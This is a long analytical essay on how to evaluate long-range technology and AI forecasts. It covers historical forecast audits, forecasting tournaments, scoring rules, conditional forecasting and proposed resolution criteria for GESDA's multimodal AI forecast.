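A large revision can be justified. In the toy example, the forecaster was right to raise her probability for the fast path from 10% to 55% when she saw the speed-up. By the same arithmetic, she should lower it if the speed-up fails to appear. The chance of seeing the speed-up was 11%, so without it the probability of the fast path should fall to 0.04 / 0.89, or 4.5%. A forecaster who would have explained away the missing speed-up and stayed at 10% isn't learning from the evidence, because only one result could have changed her mind.

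By this standard, the AI Futures Project does fairly well. In 2025, it moved its dates several years later when its estimate of AI's help with research fell. It published full distributions, which showed that its model had given the November result a very low chance. It also reported that the May figure pushed its dates back. The Redwood Research article was just as useful because it stated, seven months before METR's study, what evidence would radically change the author's forecast.

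The project does less well when it changes the target. Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one was not based on any measurement, and a forecaster can make such a change after any impressive release. The April revision would have been more convincing if he had said beforehand what an AI model would have to do for him to lower the requirement and what failure would make him raise it.

How useful the model is depends on the decision. In August, Lifland's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. That range is too wide to help a university decide how many programmers to train over the next 20 years. It is more useful to a government deciding whether to prepare emergency rules for automated AI research, because even Lifland, the author with the slowest forecast, gave a 10% chance that this first milestone would arrive within ten months.

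The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends its approach by comparing the model to a military wargame, which can improve a country's plans even though nobody can predict a war precisely. This is a good argument for preparing for short timelines but a weaker one for publishing median dates to the nearest month, because generals use wargames to find weaknesses in a plan, not to learn when the enemy will attack. Mowshowitz draws the more practical conclusion that a plan should work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027.

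Cotra's model was as uncertain as the AI Futures Project's, but its faults were easier to trace. Anyone could compare its rate of algorithmic progress with published research and see that it was too low. Only a few companies can measure the corresponding input in the newer model, the amount by which AI speeds up research, and Anthropic has hidden much of the best evidence about it. But the project's latest forecast will be tested much sooner than Cotra's. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 and none arrives, her Brier score will be 0.64. However, the forecast doesn't count if AI companies deliberately slow down, and by November the heads of several had endorsed doing so.

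## Technology forecasts made decades ago and checked since

The 25-year forecasts of AI can't be checked for a long time, but people were already forecasting technology decades ahead in the 1960s, and several researchers have since checked those forecasts. The share that came true ranges from 14% to 89% depending on the study, and much of that range comes from differences in how the researchers scored the forecasts.

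### Two lists from the 1960s

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an early Delphi study at RAND. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people. Eighty-two answered at least one questionnaire, and 35 of those worked at RAND. Six panels, on subjects such as automation, space and weapons, each answered four questionnaires about two months apart.

The panel on scientific breakthroughs first listed inventions that its members thought urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items and asked the panelists for the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods. They used the answers to calculate the year by which each panelist gave an item an even chance of having arrived. For "reliable weather forecasts", the median of these years was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

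Some answers changed a lot between rounds. The median date for widespread use of personality-control drugs moved from 2050 to 2000. Gordon and Helmer could not say why, because they had made the wording more precise and the panel had changed somewhat.

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's review of its own forecasts, gives examples but no overall score. The panelists foresaw artificial organs and automatic translation. They expected the world's population to reach 8 billion by 2100, but it had already reached 7.8 billion by 2020. One panelist predicted that armies would control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground.

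A later review of another Delphi forecast, from 1969, was less favorable. Kreling reports in *Should we trust the oracle?* that when researchers asked the original contributors to reassess their predictions, the forecasts looked over-optimistic and many contributors had become disillusioned with the whole project.

The best-known list came from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000* named 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts judge the list. As Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains, each expert independently gave each forecast a rating from 1 to 5:

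- 1: a truly remarkable prediction that had come true
- 2: a good prediction that had come true
- 3: not yet
- 4: just wrong
- 5: "What were they thinking?"

Albright counted a forecast as right if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. Under this rule, a forecast can fail even if most judges think it came true. If five judges rate a forecast 2 and three rate it 3, it fails with an average of about 2.4. If four rate it 1 and four rate it 3, it passes with an average of 2. Albright's figure therefore partly measures how impressive the forecasts were.

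The judges' favourites included cheap, high-capacity worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Near the bottom were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. In computers and communications, about 80% of the forecasts were right, while every other field came in below about 50%. (The list covered nine fields, so an average field had only about 11 forecasts, and one changed verdict would move its score by 9 points.)

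Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would have accepted even bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser points out that this implies probabilities between 17% and 83% for the second list, so they must have put the first hundred above 83%. If they gave each of the hundred a 92.5% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance. On computers and communications alone, they would have scored about 0.18.

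### Military forecasts and the choice of scoring rule

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much higher figure. They took 81 forecasts about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the US Army judged the forecasts, with at least four assessing each one.

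A forecast counted as entirely true if someone, in any country, had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale or used one, even experimentally. Judges could also give partial credit, such as 0.5 for "half true". When judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

| Category | Average score |
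|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for visible targets | 0.50 |

The top three categories, which mostly concern information, averaged 0.87, and the other four averaged 0.65. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004, or 0.035 if half-true forecasts count as false).

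Contradictions between sources slightly lowered the average score for physical technologies, the lowest-scoring category. One source predicted that aircraft would carry high-power lasers, while another predicted that laser weapons would not be available. Sources also contradicted each other about electromagnetic guns. Each contradictory pair earns roughly one point out of two whatever happens. Removing both pairs would raise the average only from 0.65 to about 0.67, so they don't explain why the category scored below the others.

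Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts pointed to a field with significant progress and active investment. This standard is very generous, since fusion power would have met it for decades.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) is at the other extreme. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of the forecasts in that study succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at longer ones. Fye and three co-authors counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a technology predicted in 1996 to arrive in 2020 had to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. If it arrived in 2005, the forecast was a failure by this rule but a complete success by Kott and Perconti's.

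The choice of rule matters for GESDA's 25-year forecast. If the forecast dates from 2023, Fye's rule counts it as correct only if the technology arrives between mid-2040 and mid-2055. General AI systems that use several data streams existed by 2026, so that part of the forecast is already wrong by Fye's rule, though right by Kott and Perconti's. Their rule suits a laboratory deciding which research to fund, but a government preparing regulations would care a great deal if a technology arrived twenty years early.

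Fye's team looked at nine attributes of the forecasts, and only forecasting method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point. The team concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. AI Impacts' respondents fit this pattern, since they were right that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem but expected it more than two decades too late.

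In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Fye's co-author Mullins applied the same 30% rule to a broader collection of forecasts, drawn from 16 documents about technology, the economy, population and other subjects, including the RAND study and *The Year 2000*. Among 423 forecasts, those based on trends were again more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Forecasts more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts for ten years ahead. This need not contradict Fye's result, because Mullins left out all the short-range forecasts, and accuracy may fall during the first decade and then level off.

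### Forecasts with probabilities attached

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 25-year forecasts that gave probabilities from the start. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them once they came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasts also covered changes to national borders.

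Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country the frequency with which such changes actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. These are the Brier scores at 25 years:

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| True frequency for every country | 0.10 | 0.17 |
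| No change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

On average, the nuclear experts had given a 72% chance to the countries that did acquire nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not. They had spent about a minute on each country.

The result is impressive, but it rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and two of them count twice because both groups forecast them. Expertise gave no advantage in forecasting borders. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters what they call a sporting chance. Their study shows that people can sometimes see 25 years ahead, but AI changes much faster than the subjects they chose.

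Predictions of AI have a worse record. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that the predicted arrival dates clustered 15 to 25 years after the predictions were made. Someone who always says "in twenty years" would have said 1980 in 1960 and 2010 in 1990. Her date depends only on when she made the prediction, so we can't learn anything about AI from it.

Many current forecasts put advanced AI roughly 20 years away. AI Impacts' 2024 survey put high-level machine intelligence about 18 years away, LEAP's experts put AGI 24 years away if it arrives this century, and Erdil expected AI to do all remote work in about 20 years. Such forecasts can still be informative, because if AI does arrive, there must be a time when it is 20 years away. A better test is whether the predicted date keeps moving later as time passes. In AI Impacts' surveys, the wait fell from 45 years in 2016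 to 18 in 2024, so the researchers were not just repeating the same interval, though their forecasts may be wrong for other reasons.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Cotra wrote her model, wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. Its researcher Luke Muehlhauser searched for past forecasting exercises that could answer this question and commissioned Mullins's study. In 2019 he concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them, and he warned against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's study.

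One of Muehlhauser's examples of vague wording is a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. He asks how accurate a weather forecast has to be to count as reliable. The two years are the quartiles from RAND's panel, and restating them as a plain prediction left out the fact that half the panelists had put their even-odds year outside that range.

Albright's judges had the same trouble, and disagreed most about ambiguous items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Kott and Perconti left out the vaguest statements and reworded the others. They also removed conditions, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available". Their score of 0.76 therefore applies to forecasts that differ somewhat from the originals. Tetlock's questions were much less ambiguous. For example, a country counted as a nuclear power only after an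 official declaration and a verifiable test explosion.

Mullins found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess but could verify only 435. If half of those 435 succeeded, the success rate for all 761 could be anywhere from 29% to 71%, depending on how many of the unverified forecasts came true. Kott and Perconti had to rely on public information about weapons and left out the most sensitive technologies. Missing data is only a small problem for Albright's study, because it is not hard to find out whether businesses use computers.

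Most of the forecasts in these studies came with no probability, so nobody can check their calibration. Kott and Perconti also ignored the discussions of uncertainty that one of their sources provided. RAND's panel did give probabilities, so its forecasts can be checked more strictly. If the panel was well calibrated, about half of the developments it forecast should have arrived by their median dates.

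Nearly all of Kott and Perconti's forecasts are predictions that some technology will exist, so anyone who answered "yes" to every item would have scored about as well as the experts. Any skill the experts had was in choosing the items, and there is no other list to compare theirs with.

Kott and Perconti describe one small study that allows a comparison with chance. In 1981, researchers predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Tetlock's study has better baselines than any of the others.

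The studies compare forecasts that differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear why some were more accurate than others. People can use quantitative methods only where someone has been keeping measurements, and those subjects may be the easiest to predict. If so, switching from experts to trend lines would not improve a forecast about machine understanding. Muehlhauser notes that such explanations are very hard to tell apart without a randomised experiment.

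He also complained that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts, and that old exercises may not resemble the forecasts people need now. The second complaint applies strongly to Tetlock's study, which has the best method but is not about technology.

Given these objections, neither 76% nor 14% is a usable estimate of the chance that a 25-year forecast of AI will come true. The evidence still shows that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, if Muehlhauser has read them correctly, because that finding requires only their stated confidence and the outcomes. It also still shows that the nuclear experts forecast successfully within a narrow subject.

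The better record of forecasts about information technologies is harder to judge. It appears in the work of Albright, Fye, and Kott and Perconti, who used different forecasts, judges and rules, so it is probably not an accident of any one method. But the forecasts about information technologies may have been easier. For example, one of the 81 military forecasts, from a book published in 2000, was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield.

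### Steady trends and AI that combines data streams

Albright has another explanation. By 1967, computers and communications equipment had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper, so forecasters could expect the trend to continue. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped sustain it.

Underestimating what a task requires also affects a forecast less when the technology improves quickly. Suppose a forecaster thinks a task needs a tenth of the computing power that it really does. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the task becomes affordable less than seven years late, so a forecast with a deadline a few decades away still has a good chance of being right. In a technology that improves by 3% a year, making up a tenfold shortfall takes 78 years.

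Albright came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and Kott and Perconti call the reasons for their own similar finding "far from obvious". Multimodal AI is a useful further test because it depends on sensors and, in robots, moving parts as well as computing.

Computing power for AI was growing quickly when GESDA made its forecast in 2023, and general models learned to handle sound and video earlier than forecast.

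Sensing had the highest score in Kott and Perconti's study, which suggests that physical technologies are not unpredictable in general. Several of the forecasts they collected were about combining data streams. One was for ground sensors that would detect enemy forces by heat, movement, sound and fumes. Another was for a network that would join satellites, drones and ground sensors into a single live picture of the battlefield. Kott and Perconti don't give scores for these two forecasts, but the categories they belong to averaged 0.95 and 0.81.

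This suggests that forecasts are more reliable for technologies with a steady trend, whether or not they are physical. Cameras have such a trend, but touch and smell sensing do not yet, and neither does the supply of paired medical data. GESDA's expectation that a concerted effort will ease the data shortage by 2033 is therefore shakier than its forecasts about sight and sound.

Fye's team found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, though it could not tell why from its data. Most of Kott and Perconti's judges gave full marks to the forecasts of robotic scout vehicles and unmanned tanks or guns. But one working system was enough for full marks, whereas GESDA expects wider use, with AI working safely beside people in shops, care and schools. Mullins illustrates the difference with flying cars. They existed by 2010, as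 one forecast had predicted, but another forecast was wrong to say they would be commonplace.

Albright's explanation gives the least support to the claim that AI will understand the world much as humans do. To support that claim, forecasters would need a measure of understanding that has improved steadily for years. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute when models can answer many of the questions without looking at the pictures.

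Granger and Jeon (2007), in *Long-term forecasting and evaluation*, argue that forecasts thirty years ahead will mostly rest on simple trend curves, and that these curves will certainly break at some unknown point. Kahn and Wiener were lucky that computing kept improving for the 33 years their forecasts covered. Growth in computing power for AI may slow around 2030. That would be too late to affect the forecast that general systems will use several data streams, but it could delay capable robots by many years.

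## Judging a forecast before its date arrives

Nobody can score a forecast about 2048 today, but readers may still have to decide how much to trust it. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts what AI forecasters should study, validating partly unresolved forecasts was among the highest priorities. The obvious method is to check how well the same people forecast the next few years, and a 2022 tournament let researchers try it.

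### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some resolving within a few years and others as late as 2100. Participants worked in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. The Institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy, because it wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

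Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The superforecasters did move closer to one another on the date of advanced AI. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of their estimates fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts, a group of only nine, rose by 35%.

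By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published that September, scored them. Three concerned the AI benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened.

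| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad gold question, a forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, and a forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. All four errors are in the same direction, but they are not independent, because better language models would raise all four results at once.

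By contrast, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million.

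The experts expected more technical progress in both AI and climate technology than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology, and the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. Someone who looked only at the AI questions would wrongly conclude that the experts were better forecasters in general.

Individual participants of both kinds easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The questions somewhat favoured these algorithms, because many concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

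### Near-term accuracy and views of 2100

The Institute also found that the most accurate participants did not share a view of the risks humanity faces by 2100. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the long-range risks were all close to zero, so readers can't settle the dispute about 2100 by adopting the views of whoever forecast 2025 best.

The Institute has found that good short-range forecasters disagree about 2100 as much as bad ones do. This doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless at long range, because nobody can measure the participants' long-range accuracy yet.

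Luck could also hide a real link. If only part of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting skill, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of variation due to skill).

If that share is 30% and the true correlation is 0.25, the observed correlation would be about 0.14. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of around 0.08, so 0.14 would fall just short of the usual threshold of two standard errors. A test of this size could easily miss a modest link.

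The score also combines questions on different subjects, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may have little to do with skill at forecasting AI. On the four AI questions alone, the domain experts did better. AI experts also expected advanced AI sooner (a median of 2046, compared with 2060 for superforecasters). This is a reason to give their earlier date more weight, but not a strong one, because anyone who leans toward fast progress will score well in a period of fast progress, even if their reasons are poor.

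More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will show whether accuracy over three years carries over to eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. Both groups will score terribly if he does and almost perfectly if he doesn't, so this question alone will reveal little about which group forecasts better.

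### Scoring against other forecasters

For its long-range questions, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this method on questions with known answers. They randomly assigned some people to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. No one can check such estimates directly, because no one can observe how many people would have died under a policy that a government didn't adopt.

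*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) finds a weakness in the first experiment. Participants had to predict the answers of superforecasters, whom they may well have trusted to be close to the truth, so their best strategy was to look for the truth themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't show what people do when they think the other forecasters are wrong.

Reciprocal scoring can reward a forecaster for hiding a better forecast, as the olympiad question shows. Suppose someone in 2022 gave AI a 50% chance of gold by 2025, and her penalty was the squared difference between her forecast and the superforecasters' 2.3%. She would have lost 0.23, while someone who repeated 2.3% would have lost nothing. Scored against what happened, her Brier score would be 0.25, better than the other person's 0.95.

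Proxy scoring has a similar weakness. As *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains, the organiser builds a stand-in for the outcome from everyone's forecasts, then scores each forecast against it with an ordinary scoring rule. One recommended stand-in is the average forecast, moved further away from 50%. This works if the group is right on average. But on the olympiad question, the average was already far too low, and the adjustment would have moved it even closer to zero.

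A survey organiser can also judge an old forecast by comparing it with a later one for the same date. AI Impacts' 2022 respondents put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 about 17 percentage points lower than the 2023 respondents did, so by this standard their estimate was too low. The 2023 respondents had more evidence, but a rise in excitement about AI would have made the earlier estimate look just as wrong.

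Some people treat skill at predicting other forecasters' views as a sign of good judgement. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) prefers superforecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk to those of domain experts, partly because people with lower estimates were better at predicting others' views. That skill may come from knowing the other forecasters well rather than knowing the subject.

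### Consistency checks

Some forecasts contradict each other, so they can't all be right whatever happens. After the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, but a 3.75% chance that it would do so by 2070. The chance by 2070 can't be higher, because any such growth by 2070 would also count as growth before 2100.

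The wording probably caused this. The question about 2070 called the event "transformative AI" and defined it by the growth rate, while the question about 2100 asked only about growth. Respondents seem to have reacted partly to the label. If so, neither number reflects a settled belief about economic growth.

Passing a consistency check shows much less about a forecast than failing one, because a consistent forecast can still be badly wrong. For example, a forecaster could consistently give AI a 2% chance of reaching olympiad gold by 2025 and a 10% chance by 2030, but AI reached it in 2025.

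Conditional forecasts allow a stricter check, because a forecaster's overall estimate has to equal the average of her estimates under each scenario, weighted by the probability she gives each scenario.

### AI's economic effects under three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for both kinds of estimate in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who took eight hours on average to complete the survey. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI capability in 2030 and forecast the US economy both overall and under each scenario.

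In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI progress to 2030 | Economists' average probability | Their median forecast of annual growth, 2025–2029 |
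|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |

Weighting the growth rates by the probabilities gives 2.47%, close to the economists' overall forecast of 2.5%, so as a group they were consistent. But depending on the question, 11–21% of individual economists' forecasts were inconsistent, for example because the overall range was too narrow to allow for the rapid scenario they had described. Some of these inconsistencies may come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers.

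If progress is rapid, experts expect annual growth of around 4% by 2050, with a median forecast of 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts. The US economy has grown by about 4% a year before, from 1951 to 1973. In that scenario, economists also expect labour-force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, to fall from 62% to 55%. By comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of this fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. They caution that the two scenarios would probably differ in ways other than AI progress.

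The study also examined why experts disagree. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. To test this, Karger and colleagues divided the variance in economists' forecasts into the part that arises within scenarios and the part that arises from differences between scenarios. They then separated uncertainty from disagreement, as Murphy and colleagues did for LEAP. These are the shares for economic growth in 2045–2049:

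| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement among economists |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of a given level of AI | 75.3% | 19.4% |
| Which level of AI arrives | 5.0% | 0.3% |

The economists disagreed far more about what AI would do to the economy than about how capable it would become, so near-term data on AI's capabilities would leave much of the dispute unresolved. If everyone learned in 2030 which scenario had come true, the typical spread of the growth forecasts would shrink only from 2.17 percentage points to about 2.11. News of rapid progress might even widen the spread, since the economists' pooled forecast for growth in 2025–2029 had a standard deviation of 1.98 points under the rapid scenario, compared with 1.49 overall.

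Evidence from LEAP supports the same conclusion. Its members answered similar questions in February 2026 and gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but their economic forecasts differed little.

The analysis probably understates how much the pace of AI matters. It compares the rapid scenario with the other two combined, so it ignores the difference between slow and moderate progress. For growth in 2025–2029, using all three rows of the first table raises the share of variance between scenarios from about 5% to about 8.5%, which is still small. More seriously, respondents may have interpreted "rapid" very differently. If one economist pictured superintelligence and another pictured something barely beyond the moderate scenario, the analysis would count their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents'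 written explanations described broadly similar scenarios.

### Conditional trees

Economists can disagree about AI's effects even when they agree about AI itself, but on other long-range questions an early event might change people's minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for such events by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by, say, 2030 and would greatly raise their estimate, and said what their new estimate would be if it happened. The interviewer repeated this for later dates to build a chain of events leading toward extinction.

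The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how the answer would change their forecast for 2100. To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues used entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when a probability is 50%:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the milestone has probability *c*, and the long-range outcome has probability *u* now, *u₁* if the milestone happens and *u₀* if it doesn't, then

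share of uncertainty removed = 1 − [c H(u₁) + (1 − c) H(u₀)] / H(u).

The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. On average, learning the answer would remove 6.3% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction. The researchers also tested ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, and the best of these would remove 0.28%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative as the popular ones.

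The questions people most like to forecast don't seem to be the ones that would change their long-range views. But this evidence comes from eight people who spent at most a minute on each question. The answer to even the best question would leave them with almost 94% of their uncertainty.

The direction of a change can also be hard to interpret, because a conditional forecast combines what an event would show about AI with how people would respond, and these can have opposite effects on the estimate. The experts considered extinction more than twice as likely if AI first caused a serious political or economic incident by 2030, such as preventing many people from voting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that such an incident might lower the risk by alarming governments into action. The Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question.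 It added that in another study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, the worried participants would lower their estimates after incidents that killed many people.

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* also suggests putting your own probabilities into someone else's tree. If the result matches your usual forecast, the two of you probably disagree about the probabilities rather than about which events matter.

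### Hindcasting

A hindcast tests a forecasting method on the past. The analyst applies the method using only data up to an earlier date, then compares the forecast with what happened next. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies.

Chess would be a good subject for a hindcast in AI. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated from the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, Russell and Norvig correctly predicted that a program would surpass Garry Kasparov in 1997. That was a real forecast, but it looked only two years ahead. A hindcast could use only the ratings up to 1977 to test whether the same method worked over twenty years.

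The danger is that an analyst who already knows that chess ratings kept rising might never think of testing the measures of progress that researchers abandoned because nothing improved. There is also too little history, since AI research is about seventy years old and contains only two complete 25-year periods that don't overlap.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis measures how far a forecast moves when an assumption changes. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to do this for influential AI forecasting models. In Hadshar's published analysis of Cotra's model, using superforecasters' inputs more than halved the probability for 2050. The result shows that the forecast depends heavily on its inputs, but it doesn't show which inputs are right.

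Changing one assumption at a time can also mislead. In the 2026 survey, the economists' median forecast for growth in 2045–2049 was 2.5% overall and 3.5% after rapid AI progress. If these medians are treated as averages and rapid progress is given a 14% chance, the implied growth without it is about 2.3%.

| Change to the economists' assumptions | Overall growth forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
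| Raise the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% | 2.9% |
| Use the AI experts' 5.3% for growth after rapid progress | 2.8% |
| Make both changes | 3.8% |

The two changes add 1.3 points together but only about 0.4 and 0.3 separately, so each assumption seems less important when changed alone. News about the pace of AI also matters about two and a half times as much to someone who shares the AI experts' view of AI's effects as to the median economist.

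### What AI forecasters' results show

AI systems can now forecast too. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that professional forecasters had beaten them "by a large margin" in all of Metaculus' quarterly competitions. But Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026, with a team of ten professionals leading a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

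LEAP's members have forecast when AI will beat a human baseline on a different test, ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues created to compare AI systems' forecasts on a standard set of questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the test's 2024 human baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The Metaculus tie doesn't show whether those forecasts are right, because the two tests compare AI with different people.

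These results show that AI can turn current information into good probabilities for the next few months, but not that it can forecast decades ahead. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, correctly makes this point about Metaculus' short-term questions. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy over three years didn't help identify which view of 2100 to trust, and accuracy over three months is an even weaker guide.

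AI systems may also get some of their accuracy by copying other forecasts. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment reports that GPT-4.5, an older model, mostly copied market forecasts when the prompt included them. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and were identical to them on 26 of 122 questions. A model asked about household robots in 2048 would have no well-informed market to copy.

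AI could make a new kind of hindcast possible. Developers could train a model only on text from before 2000, ask it for 25-year forecasts and score them immediately. Even if no later text leaked into the training data, the test would cover a single period of history, in which many of the outcomes were related.

### GESDA's forecast as three questions

None of these methods works on GESDA's 25-year forecast as it stands, because it has neither a probability nor resolution criteria. The questions below would supply the criteria, assuming the 25 years end in 2048.

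| Subject | Deadline | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|---|
| Combining streams | End of 2048 | A general AI model on public sale correctly answers 90% of 1,000 new questions that each require at least two of sight, sound, touch and smell. Its accuracy must fall by at least 30 percentage points when testers remove a required stream. |
| Understanding surroundings | End of 2048 | In 100 unfamiliar homes, robots controlled by one AI system complete at least as many of 20 household tasks as adults who are also new to the homes. |
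| Early milestone | End of 2030 | In the same household test, the robots complete at least half as many tasks as the adults. |

The first question involves removing data streams because models can often answer multimodal tests without using the pictures. It also includes touch and smell because general models already combined text, images, sound and video by 2026.

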